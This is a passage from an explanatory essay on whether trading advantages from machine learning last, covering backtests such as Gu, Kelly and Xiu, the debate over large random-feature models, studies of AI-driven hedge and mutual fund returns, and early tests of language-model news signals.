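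Another test is whether a rival could copy a fund's advantage without hiring its staff. Teece distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, from tacit knowledge, which they can pass on only by showing others how. Medallion's advantage was a secret tool if a rival could run a stolen copy of its code and make similar trades equally well, and at least partly skill if the copy would soon fail without the staff.

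Renaissance sued the hedge fund Millennium in 2003 after Millennium hired two former Renaissance researchers. They reportedly made about $100 million there before Millennium agreed to dismiss them. Their knowledge was evidently valuable outside Renaissance, but it is unclear whether the profits came from Renaissance's methods or the researchers' own talent.

### The claim as practitioners make it now

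Investment managers now apply the third premise to AI. In July 2026 Andrew Chin, the chief AI officer of the asset manager AllianceBernstein, argued in Advisor Perspectives that AI will probably follow the pattern of earlier tools, which gave early users an edge until others adopted them. His examples are spreadsheets in the 1980s, then risk models, the internet and, in the 2010s, alternative data such as satellite images. Chin expects lasting advantages to come from how a firm builds AI into its work, especially from its record of the times analysts corrected or rejected a model's output, because competitors can license the same model but not that record.

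The commentary gives no returns for any of these tools, and its list leaves out speed, where faster firms kept earning more even after everyone had the equipment. The record of corrections is also an odd example of skill. Once a firm has written it down and fed it into a model, a departing employee could in principle take a copy, so it is closer to a private dataset. It would be valuable only if the analysts' corrections tended to be right, so judging its value still requires measuring their skill.

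Quantitative managers made a similar case at a London conference in October 2025. Timothee Consigny, chief technology officer of H2O Asset Management, said generative AI had given everyone a car as fast as a Formula 1 racer, but not everyone could drive it (Business Insider, *The quants who built computer-run trading strategies...*, 2025). David Shelton of Bank of America said AI companies were "giving away the code," and Haoxue Wang of Millennium said that what a firm feeds a model matters more than the model's original training.

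These speakers know the business, but they also have an interest in the claim. AllianceBernstein charges clients for active management, and the conference speakers' jobs depend on funds needing people who can use the tools well. Firms can also benefit from enthusiasm about the tools themselves. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management thought generative AI might be overhyped, yet he said it had helped sell his firm's funds by making investors more comfortable with computers. None of them offered evidence that better users had earned higher returns, and the models they were judging are now more than a year old.

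### The same software for every fund

If every fund received the same trading software overnight, including Medallion's, and nobody could change it for a month, funds with the same data would get the same forecasts and try to make the same trades. Prices would adjust faster, and the gain from each forecast would shrink.

Differences in trading costs would then matter more. Suppose two funds use the same software, and a forecast is worth 4 basis points per trade before the software spreads. The fund that pays 1 basis point to trade keeps 3, and the fund that pays 3 keeps 1. If competition halves the forecast's value to 2 basis points, the first fund still earns 1, but the second would lose 1, so it stops trading.

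Private data would also keep some forecasts different. Funds with patient lenders could hold their positions through a week like the one in August 2007, while others would have to sell. A small fund could put all its money into trades too small to matter to a large one. Some differences in returns would be due to luck, and a month would be far too short to tell which.

Little of this is skill in the usual sense. A rich firm can buy data and faster connections, and an old one may have inherited good relations with lenders. The third premise should therefore be that alpha lasts for firms that have something scarce to combine with a tool, or that keep the tool itself scarce. Skilled people are one such asset. Medallion's returns suggest that they can be extremely valuable in the right market, but RIEF's clients had many of the same people working for them and did slightly worse than the index.

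Judgment would still matter during the month in cases the software doesn't cover, such as the merger news that Thorp's colleague watched for. It would matter much more after the month, when funds could change their copies. Teams better at finding new signals and discarding false ones would then pull ahead again, for as long as people remained better at that work than the software.

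## How well machine learning predicts returns

Machine learning automates part of the search for signals. In the older approach, a researcher proposes a rule, such as buying recent losers, and a computer tests it. With machine learning, the researcher supplies predictors and a history of returns, and an algorithm works out how to combine the predictors. Chen and Velikov calculated that the average published signal earned almost nothing after costs since 2005, but that average treats each signal separately, and many weak signals might still be profitable together.

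The algorithm can also find interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another. A plain linear regression gives each predictor a fixed weight. A researcher can add a term for a particular combination, but 94 predictors form 4,371 pairs and 134,044 triples, too many to consider by hand.

A neural network builds such combinations out of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a company's size and its last monthly return each run from −1 for the lowest stock to 1 for the highest, and a neuron calculates

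$$\max(0,\; -\text{size} - \text{return} - 1)$$

For a very small company (−0.9) whose stock fell sharply (−0.8), the output is 0.7. The output is zero for an equally small company whose stock did slightly better than most (0.2), and for a large company (0.9) whose stock fell just as sharply. The neuron responds only to small companies whose stocks did badly, though no one programmed it to do so. Training finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce forecasting errors on past data.

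### Why markets are harder than photographs

The same flexibility has worked extremely well on images and text, but market data is much harder to learn from. AQR's *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different* compares stock picking with recognizing cats. A person sorting a thousand photographs will spot nearly every cat, so the signal is strong. Stock returns have a weak signal because they depend mostly on news that nobody could forecast. Competition keeps the signal weak, because traders who can predict a price rise buy the stock until little of the rise is left.

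The history is also short, and researchers have to wait for new returns, whereas they can take more photographs at any time. Sixty years contain 720 months, and the thousands of stocks traded each month move together too much to count as thousands of independent observations.

Finally, markets change when people trade on what they have learned, whereas cats don't change as software gets better at recognizing them. This comparison comes from *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, a paper by Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz that Institutional Investor covered in 2019 in *AQR’s Problem With Machine Learning*. These changes in markets make the shortage of data worse. A model trained on fifty years of returns learns patterns that may have disappeared, while five years of returns include too few months to tell a pattern from noise.

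### Thirteen models and 920 predictors

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) is the standard test of these methods on stocks. It uses monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016 and 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns. It combines these characteristics with eight economic variables and adds industry labels, for a total of 920 predictors.

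They first trained 13 models on data through 1974 and used the next 12 years to choose settings, such as how heavily to penalize complexity. They then forecast returns from 1987 through 2016, refitting the models each year with the data available by then. Their measure of accuracy was the out-of-sample R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}$$

Here $r$ is a stock's monthly return above the risk-free rate and $\hat r$ is the forecast of it. A model that always forecasts zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

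Each month, the researchers bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecast returns and shorted the 10% with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. The Sharpe ratios below are annual and exclude trading costs.

| Model | R², all stocks | R², 1,000 largest | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, all 920 predictors | −3.46% | −11.28% | – |
| Regression on size, value and momentum | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.61 |
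| Penalized regression (elastic net) | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| Regression on a few combined predictors | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.88 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.98 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, four hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 1.35 |

Ordinary regression on all 920 predictors fitted so much noise that forecasting zero would have been much better. Penalties on large coefficients fixed this, and trees and neural networks then improved on the penalized regressions. The improvement seems to come from interactions between predictors, because a model that allowed curved effects but no interactions reached only 0.19%. In the network's forecasts, for example, small companies' stocks tended to rebound after a bad month, while the main effect among large companies was that stocks fell back after a good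 month. Networks with more than three hidden layers forecast no better, probably because there was too little data to train them.

The four-layer network's portfolio earned 2.26% a month. Its alpha was 1.76% a month after controlling for six factors, including momentum, with a t-statistic of 6. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.35 was the best of many models, so some of it could be luck. But when Gu and colleagues chose each year's model using only earlier data, the ratio was still 1.23. The networks' lead in forecast accuracy over penalized regression is less certain, since it was only marginally significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best portfolio lost 33% in its worst month.

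### What an R-squared of 0.4% is worth

An R-squared of 0.4% sounds useless. A formula by the economists Campbell and Thompson, which Gu and colleagues use, converts it into a Sharpe ratio:

$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{SR^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

$SR$ is the ratio from simply holding an asset, and $SR^*$ is the ratio from holding more of it when the forecast is high and less when it is low. For an asset with a monthly ratio of 0.15,

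$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.0225 + 0.004}{0.996}} \approx 0.163$$

This raises the annual ratio from about 0.52 to 0.57, a gain that would take an investor decades to notice.

The same accuracy produces a much higher information ratio when applied across many stocks. An R-squared of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.004} = 0.063$ between forecasts and returns, which Kahn would put between good and great. By Grinold's rule, 100 independent stocks give 1,200 bets a year and an information ratio of 0.063 × √1,200, or about 2.2.

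The sample had more than 6,200 stocks in an average month, for which Grinold's rule would give an unrealistic ratio of 17. The actual ratio was 1.35, which the rule would give for about 38 independent bets a month. The comparison is rough, because the portfolio held only a fifth of the stocks and put most of its money in the larger ones. But much of the gap is probably due to correlated forecast errors, which the rule ignores.

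### What survives costs

The Sharpe ratio rose to 2.45 when Gu and colleagues gave every stock in the portfolio the same weight, but fell to 1.69 when they then removed the smallest companies. Much of the higher figure therefore came from stocks that a large fund could hardly buy without moving the price. The networks also had a high monthly turnover of 110% to 130%, compared with 23% for a strategy that sorts stocks by size.

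*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, by Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), examined how much such profits depend on stocks and periods in which trading is difficult. Profits fell considerably when the researchers left out microcaps, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced them further because the models traded often and took extreme positions. Deep learning signals still made money on long positions and in recent years, with little downside risk. Gains on long positions are easier to collect because the fund doesn't have to borrow shares.

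These results seem to conflict with the table above, where the networks' forecasts were most accurate for the 1,000 largest companies. The likely explanation is that R-squared measures how accurately a network forecasts a stock's whole return, including the part it shares with the market, while a long-short portfolio cancels most of that part. The three-layer network forecast the S&P 500 with an R-squared of 1.80%, so some of its accuracy on large stocks probably came from forecasting the market, which did little to help predict which stocks would beat others.

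Investors also already knew many of the patterns that machine learning models use. The most useful predictors in Gu and colleagues' models were recent price trends, trading liquidity and volatility, and Avramov and colleagues found that the stocks their models picked were mispriced in ways consistent with most known anomalies. Machine learning seems to exploit these patterns more efficiently, and the largest returns remain where trading is expensive.

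### Twelve thousand features from twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) prove that, under their assumptions, simple models understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They argue for using many parameters, contrary to statisticians' traditional advice to use as few as possible.

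*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) describes an experiment that forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 predictors, including interest rates, valuation ratios and the previous month's return. A computer created 12,000 features, each by multiplying every predictor by a random number, adding up the results and taking the sine or cosine of the total. It then fitted these features to only the latest 12 months of returns. A strategy based on the forecasts held more of the market when the forecast was higher. The paper reports that this strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 on data from 1926 to 2020, and that its alpha relative to holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9.

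Even a model with a thousand features for every observation doesn't produce wild forecasts. A simplified example with only one month of data shows why. Suppose the market rose 2% that month and the model's only feature equaled 0.1. The coefficient must be 0.2 to fit the return. If the feature is −0.1 the next month by chance, the model forecasts a 2% fall.

If the model instead has 100 features, each equal to 0.1 or −0.1, countless sets of coefficients fit the 2% return exactly. The algorithm picks the set with the smallest coefficients, all 0.002 or −0.002. If the features' signs are random the next month, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical forecast is a move of only 0.2%. The larger model therefore fits the past perfectly but still forecasts smaller moves. Kelly argues that extra features also bring the model closer to the true relation between predictors and returns, so its Sharpe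 ratio keeps rising. He advises using as many features as the computer can handle.

### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money on historical data but denies that it learned anything from the predictors. When a model has more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it trained on:

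$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12} r_{t-11}$$

The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble the current ones. With thousands of these random features, the similarity between two months is close to $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between their predictors. A distance of 0.3 gives a similarity of 0.84, and 0.8 gives 0.28.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months look most like the present and usually get the largest weights. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, every past month looks less similar to the present, and the model takes smaller positions. If the model had decades of training data, it could find similar conditions in the distant past and learn what followed them, but with 12 months it can only average the recent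 past.

Nagel then built a momentum strategy without machine learning. Its weights fall linearly from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and it divides its position by the recent variance of the predictors. He ran both strategies on real returns and on artificial returns that tended to reverse.

| | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns: information ratio | 0.26 | 0.39 |
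| Real returns: t-statistic of alpha | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Artificial reversals: information ratio | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Artificial reversals: t-statistic of alpha | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The t-statistic of 2.4 is lower than Kelly's because Nagel did not rescale the returns. Once he controlled for the simple rule, the complex model's t-statistic fell to 0.9. On the artificial returns, the complex model kept buying after rises and lost money, though a model that learned from its data should have stopped. The loss is not quite statistically significant, but the same behavior follows independently from the algebra.

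Nagel also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that had the same persistence and volatility but little of the originals' information about returns. The strategy performed almost as well. Nearly all of its gains came before the 1970s.

### The replies and the newer tests

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that the criticisms barely affect their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the fitting method shrinks the coefficients. Buncic had found that larger models lost their advantage when he averaged forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model. This is a fair answer, but Nagel's objection to the 12-month experiment still stands,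 because the method of averaging hardly matters at 12,000 features.

The distinction between nominal and effective complexity can also count against large models. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability of returns, which can be higher than what any fitted model achieves. Bad forecasts may then mean only that the data are too short, but a fund still cannot trade on a relation that nobody has enough data to learn.

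Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give reasons to doubt that there was much to learn. They point out that a model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty has only one effective parameter, its average forecast, while an ordinary regression on 15 predictors has 16. In their tests of market forecasts, neither heavily penalized nor unpenalized models beat the historical average return. When they centered the predictors by subtracting each one's average, the original strategy could no longer time the market. They conclude that the model had been tracking the historical average. This is compatible with Nagel's account, since the average of the last 12 months' returns is a momentum signal.

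Guo and colleagues also show that a model's errors can fall as it grows even if the predictors contain no information. Errors rise until there are about as many features as months of data, then fall. In the example with 100 features, the larger model's errors shrank because its forecasts moved closer to zero, not because it had learned more about the market. If a model becomes more accurate as it grows, that is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it also beats a simple average.

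Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two sides. He calculates how much shrinkage a random-feature model needs before it can beat a forecast of zero. With less shrinkage than that, the model cannot beat zero however strong the signal is. It needs a stronger signal if the relation between predictors and returns changes after training, and extra features make the damage worse if the signal weakens. With enough shrinkage, his model's portfolios still outperformed a short-term reversal strategy. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 features for 12 months of data because, in practice, the gains from adding features disappear beyond about 50 per observation.

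The critics seem to be right about the 12-month experiment, but their case against large models of individual stocks is weaker. Kelly describes models that turn 130 company characteristics into thousands of factors and outperform standard factor models out of sample. Nagel says his mechanism applies only partly to these models, because they can learn from similar companies as well as from recent months. Kelly's lecture also describes a version that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Transformers relate each input to the others, so they could use news in one company's data to forecast another's return. Models of individual stocks have more data to learn from than a market-timing model, but they incur the same trading costs that Avramov and colleagues counted against earlier networks.

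### From a backtest to a fund

A backtest that uses only past returns can still benefit from later knowledge. Gu and colleagues took their 94 characteristics from academic research, much of which was published during or after their test period. A fund in 1987 could not have compiled that list. It also could not have trained the same networks, because two of the techniques they used date from 2014 and 2015. As with the early profits in pairs trading, the backtest shows what the method would have earned before anyone had it.

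Those returns should be lower now that the method is public. If they fell by 58%, as McLean and Pontiff estimated for individual signals after publication, the Sharpe ratio of 1.35 would drop to 0.57 at the same volatility, before trading costs. An investor would then need about 12 years of live returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, instead of about two years. A combination of signals might stay profitable longer than a single one, because rivals have to reproduce the whole model. But the portfolios' short positions made almost no money after 2000, even in the original test.

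A backtest is more useful for rejecting a model than for predicting a fund's returns. If the model cannot beat a simple momentum rule on the same data, clients have no reason to pay for the complexity. If it keeps making the same trades on artificial data that lacks the pattern it supposedly found, it has not learned that pattern. A model that passes both checks and still makes money after costs in large stocks is worth trying with real money. But its past returns cannot show how many other funds will trade on the same forecasts, which will affect how much of the profit is left.

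## How funds that trade by machine learning have performed

Unlike backtests, the returns of real funds already reflect competition from others trading on the same forecasts. The closest test of the historical pattern is *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), which compares AI-driven hedge funds, which use machine learning to predict prices or generate trades, with other hedge funds over 20 years. The AI-driven funds did better at first, but their advantage later disappeared, even for early adopters.

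### Twenty years of returns

US investment advisers describe their business in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 116,000 of these filings from 2012 to 2024. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous," where AI directly drives investment decisions, to "AI Risk Disclosure," where the adviser mentions AI only in a warning about risks. The researchers also matched the filings to job postings to see which advisers were hiring for AI skills.

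For returns, they used a commercial database of hedge funds covering 2005 through 2024. They classified 7,896 US funds by their strategy descriptions and counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for prediction and trading signals. Funds that used AI only to save analysts time did not count.

Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat the others by about 50 basis points a month, or 6% a year. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results are consistent with a monthly advantage that shrank by about 6 basis points each year, which would eliminate a 50-basis-point advantage in a little over eight years.

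A small advantage could have persisted without being statistically detectable. If the gap between the two groups had a volatility of 4% a year, the standard error of its average over the eight years from 2017 through 2024 would be 4%/√8, or 1.4% a year, which is about 12 basis points a month. A true advantage of that size would have an expected t-statistic of only 1. But an advantage as large as the original 50 basis points a month would have been hard to miss.

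### Why the advantage faded

NBER reports that early adopters' outperformance also faded after 2017, so the average did not fall only because later entrants were worse at machine learning. The typical early adopter lost its lead despite years of practice, which weakens the premise that skilled use gives a lasting advantage. A few funds may still have kept an advantage that the average hides.

The funds' own growth is not a convincing explanation either, because most of it came after the advantage had faded. AI-driven funds held roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of US hedge fund assets in the database from 2014 through 2020, and their share reached 1.2% to 1.4% only in 2022 to 2024.

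Some of the funds in the comparison group probably began using machine learning without saying so, which would shrink the measured gap even if machine learning still worked. This can explain only part of the decline. If machine learning adds 50 basis points a month and 30% of the comparison funds adopt it, the gap falls to 35 basis points. The gap would reach zero only if all of them adopted it, and people still choose the trades at many hedge funds.

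Competition for the same patterns seems more likely, including from quantitative funds that find them by other methods. Luck may have contributed to the early figure, since AI-driven funds held almost none of the industry's assets before 2013. The record fits the second premise, that alpha shrinks as tools spread, but doesn't show whose competition reduced it.

### The same adviser's other funds

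AI-driven funds might have done well early on simply because better firms were the first to try AI. Chen and colleagues therefore compared them with non-AI funds run by the same adviser. The AI-driven funds beat those non-AI funds by about 35 basis points a month.

The sibling result is probably an average of good early years and poor later ones, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the decline. NBER reports the sibling gap as a single figure, without splitting it at 2017, and the return data begin in 2005. An advantage of 50 basis points for the 12 years through 2016 and none for the next eight would average 30, which is close to the reported 35. If the later years count for more because there were more AI-driven funds by then, the expected average is below 30, so the advantage over siblings may have lasted somewhat longer than the advantage over hedge funds in general.

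The comparison controls for a firm's reputation and overall quality, but not for how the firm divides its best people and ideas among its funds. Renaissance's funds show how much this division could matter.

In 2025, by contrast, a Bridgewater Associates fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning gained 11%, while the firm's flagship, Pure Alpha II, gained 34%, according to Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*. The machine learning fund was also slightly below the industry average of about 12.6% reported in Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Turn Chaos Into Cash for Best Gains in 16 Years* (2026). But 2025 was Pure Alpha II's best year ever, after it earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024. Pure Alpha II could also have gained more by making larger bets, even if its forecasts were no better.

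### Two opposite findings about correlation

NBER reports that the average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for non-AI funds. AI-driven funds also moved together less than others in the same strategy category, which suggests that they had not all found the same signals. If all funds are equally volatile, dividing money equally among 100 funds with a correlation of 0.124 reduces a client's risk about as much as dividing it among 8 independent funds. With a correlation of 0.021, it reduces risk about as much as 32 independent funds would.

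The paper's August 2025 abstract said that AI funds showed greater comovement than non-AI funds, but the abstract of the May 2026 revision by Chen and colleagues said they showed less. Neither version explains the change. The most likely cause is a different way of measuring comovement. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes the newer result as a correlation of benchmark-adjusted returns, which are returns minus those of a comparison portfolio. *AI-driven investing*, from the University of Melbourne, the lead researcher's institution, likewise says that AI funds' performance differs more from that of other funds once it is adjusted for risk.

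An adjustment of this kind can easily reverse the result. AI-driven funds are concentrated in macro strategies, which bet on whole markets such as currencies, bonds and commodities. Suppose each fund's return is the sum of a part that all macro funds share and an independent part, each with a volatility of 2% a month. Two such funds have a correlation of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, even if their models have nothing in common. Subtracting the shared part lowers the correlation to zero. Other hedge funds follow many different strategies, so their unadjusted returns would have less in common.

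If this explanation is right, the adjusted figure is the better evidence on whether the funds used the same signals, and it suggests that they mostly did not. The unadjusted figure also matters to a client who owns several of the funds, because a bad month for macro strategies could hurt them all.

### Funds that the data miss or mislabel

All of this evidence depends on what funds say about themselves. A manager can advertise AI that has little influence on trades, or use it heavily without saying so. The statements managers do make are also hard to classify. Meng and Chen searched 1,067 advisers' brochures for AI-related terms and found them in 365. They then used an AI model to identify, from the sentences around those terms, which advisers claimed to use AI in investment research or decisions. A second model, given the same passages and rule, identified 47 advisers that the first had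 not and left out 71 that it had. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the labels as not robust if kappa was below 0.60.

That test used different documents from the strategy descriptions Chen and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that their labels are equally unstable. Random mislabeling would make AI and non-AI funds look more alike than they are, so the true early advantage may have been larger than the measured one. Meng and Chen compared the returns of registered funds, such as mutual funds, from 2019 to 2026. They did not find that the returns of funds whose advisers disclosed AI use moved together more than those of other funds.

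Funds also choose whether to report to a commercial database, and those that do usually want clients. Successful funds have more reason to report, but a closed fund like Medallion has almost none. If the best users of machine learning are secretive, the study could have missed the lasting alpha that the third premise predicts. Judging by the AI-driven funds' share of assets, the database covered roughly $0.9 trillion to $1 trillion in US funds, while Bloomberg puts the worldwide industry at $5 trillion.

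The AI-driven funds managed about $12 billion in total in 2024, not much more than Medallion alone. They made up about 2.7% of the sample's funds in 2023, which is at most about 213 funds, and fewer if any of the 7,896 in the sample had closed by then. They were also concentrated in macro strategies. A macro fund trades a few dozen markets rather than thousands of stocks, so it has less data to learn from and makes fewer independent bets. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the stock-picking networks that Gu and colleagues tested.

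*Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a smaller study by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, examined funds that promote their use of AI, most of which aim to build it into systematic strategies. These funds had not performed significantly better than other funds, and their number had peaked in 2023.

### Mutual funds that agree with a neural network

Mutual funds have to disclose their holdings, so researchers can study those instead of relying on what the funds say. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a neural network on the kind of company data that Gu and colleagues used, plus text from more than 2 million company filings, 697 million news articles and 261,179 transcripts of earnings calls. They then measured how far 5,024 US stock funds leaned toward the shares the network rated highly.

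In simplified form, a fund scores points when its holdings differ from its benchmark index in the direction of the forecast. If a stock makes up 3% of the index and the network expects it to do well, a fund that holds 5% scores 2 points, and one that holds 1% scores −2. The fund's score for the quarter is the total across all its stocks.

From 2002 through 2022, the tenth of funds with the highest scores beat the tenth with the lowest by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The link between scores and performance was stronger after 2010 than before. It was also more than twice as strong when the scores came from the full network instead of a simpler linear model or a network given only numbers or only text.

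A fund can own the stocks a network favors without using one. If the forecasts are good, funds that hold those stocks will do well however they chose them, and better forecasts will widen their lead over other funds. There is some evidence of actual use, since fund companies with more AI specialists had higher scores, as did the few funds that described themselves as AI funds. But high-scoring funds traded relatively little, whereas Gu and colleagues' networks replaced their whole portfolio about every month. Hu and colleagues attribute the low trading to careful management of trading costs, but it is at least as plausible that many of these managers chose the same stocks by ordinary analysis.

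The choice of comparison group also enlarges the gap. The lowest-scoring funds tended to trade against the network's forecasts rather than ignore them, so part of the 2.4% to 3.0% reflects the returns they gave up by being wrong.

### Companies that hire AI specialists

Hiring is closer to a direct measure of AI use. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, used online job postings to estimate the share of AI specialists at companies that run US mutual funds, and used GPT-4 to filter out jobs unrelated to AI or asset management. The average share was about 2%. From 2017 to 2022, funds at companies in the top fifth by AI share beat those at companies in the bottom fifth by 2.89% a year. After Zhang controlled for fund characteristics, a share one standard deviation higher was still associated with annual returns about 0.9 percentage points higher. The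 improvement came from picking stocks, especially those with a lot of public information, and not from timing the market.

| Study | Sign of machine learning | Years | Advantage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, hedge funds | Strategy description | Before 2017 | About 6% |
| Chen and colleagues, hedge funds | Strategy description | 2017–2024 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Hu and colleagues, mutual funds | Holdings that match a network's forecasts | 2002–2022 | 2.4–3.0%, top tenth against bottom tenth |
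| Zhang, mutual funds | AI hiring | 2017–2022 | 2.89%, top fifth against bottom fifth |

Zhang finds an advantage in nearly the same years in which Chen and colleagues find none. The difference may be real, because mutual funds that pick stocks have more data to learn from than macro hedge funds do, and the mutual funds' rivals may have been slower to adopt AI.

But Zhang's measure is also harder to separate from the general quality of a company. It gives every fund at a company the same score, including those that never use the AI team's work, so it can't be used to compare funds within a company, as Chen and colleagues did. A company that can afford AI specialists can probably afford better data and analysts too. Zhang's controls, which include hiring quality, are unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Hu and colleagues found that AI hiring no longer predicted returns once they accounted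 for what funds owned. They think AI hiring includes staff who work on things other than investment.

The mutual fund studies therefore leave open the possibility that machine learning remained profitable in stock picking after it stopped being profitable in hedge funds' macro trading. Neither study shows this conclusively, and both end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

### China's quantitative funds in 2025

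Chinese quantitative funds gained an average of 30.5% in 2025, more than double the average of their global rivals, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Funds run by High-Flyer, whose founder Liang Wenfeng also started the AI company DeepSeek, gained an average of 56.6%.

Much of this came from the rising stock market. Chinese private funds of all kinds returned 25.68% on average, and *China private investment funds achieved 25% return in 2025* (Li, 2026) attributes their strong year to rising shares. In 2024, High-Flyer had dropped its market-neutral products, which try to cancel out the market's movements. Its funds now own stocks and try to beat an index, so even a fund with no alpha would have made money when the index rose.

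A fairer comparison is with people who also pick Chinese stocks. Quantitative funds that only buy shares gained 35%, over 10 percentage points more than their discretionary rivals, according to PaiPaiWang, a consultancy cited by Bloomberg. Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers* cites the broker Citic Securities, which puts the gain at 44.7% and the lead at more than 20 points. The two estimates differ widely for the same year, which is a reason for caution. PaiPaiWang can rank only products whose managers share data, and its pool shrank in 2025 after regulators tightened disclosure rules.

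Even if quantitative funds beat human managers by 20 points, that doesn't show whether funds that use machine learning do better than funds that use simpler models. The quantitative funds and the human managers may also have owned different kinds of companies in a year when that mattered a great deal.

Investors have since put much more money into these funds. Hedgeweek reports that the sector's assets more than doubled in a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, and that investors increasingly choose managers for their AI capabilities instead of relying on track records alone. But in the United States, Chen and colleagues found no sign that investors gave funds extra money just for disclosing that they use AI. Chinese funds' lead over their indexes narrowed sharply in 2026, as one would expect if more money were being traded on the same signals.

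### The strong months of 2026

Quantitative funds elsewhere also did well for much of 2026. Managed futures funds, which trade futures contracts and often follow price trends, gained 14.34% from January through September, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. That was their fourth-best result for those months in 29 years. Quantitative stock funds gained 5.43% in the third quarter, the best in 24 years. The figures come from indices compiled by the research firm PivotalPath, which classed 14.2 percentage points of the managed futures gain as alpha.

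That alpha is only the part of the funds' return that their usual relationship with the S&P 500 does not explain. Without any machine learning, a fund that buys whatever has risen and shorts whatever has fallen can do very well when oil keeps rising or bonds keep falling. Its return will look like alpha if the stock market is the only factor in the regression.

Nine months is also too short to distinguish alpha from luck. If the managed futures index has a volatility of 10% a year, an alpha of 14.2% over nine months gives a t-statistic of about 1.6. Even that overstates the evidence, because the period attracted attention for its high returns. Institutional Investor reported that the same strategies were among the worst performers in 2025. Changes in the markets explain the swing better than changes in AI tools, which did not get worse in 2025 and then suddenly improve.

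The stock funds' results are harder to interpret because many investors spent 2026 betting on AI companies. A simple momentum rule would have bought those shares after they rose, so a fund could have profited from them without using AI. In October, both human-run and systematic stock portfolios lost money as investors sold crowded AI positions and momentum reversed, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Funds meant to be independent of the market lost 2.48%, their worst October on record.

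Goldman Sachs data in HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) show how much different kinds of fund had come to depend on the same shares. Stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day from the start of the pandemic through 2025, but they did so three times in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

If AI raises returns, funds that use machine learning should outperform funds that trade the same markets by older rules over the same months. PivotalPath's indices average both kinds of fund together, so they can't show whether this happens.

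## Language models as a source of trading signals

Most of the signals described so far start as numbers, such as prices, accounting ratios or counts of parked cars. News is text, and older trading software mostly counted its positive and negative words. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can sort headlines by their likely effect on a company without any training on stock returns. Because these models are cheap and available to everyone, the alpha from them should shrink quickly if alpha shrinks as tools spread.

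### From a headline to a trade

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, updated October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang ran an early test of this idea. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 one headline at a time, told it to act as a financial expert, and asked whether the news was good or bad for a named company's stock price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good news) as 1, "no" (bad news) as −1, and "unknown" as 0.

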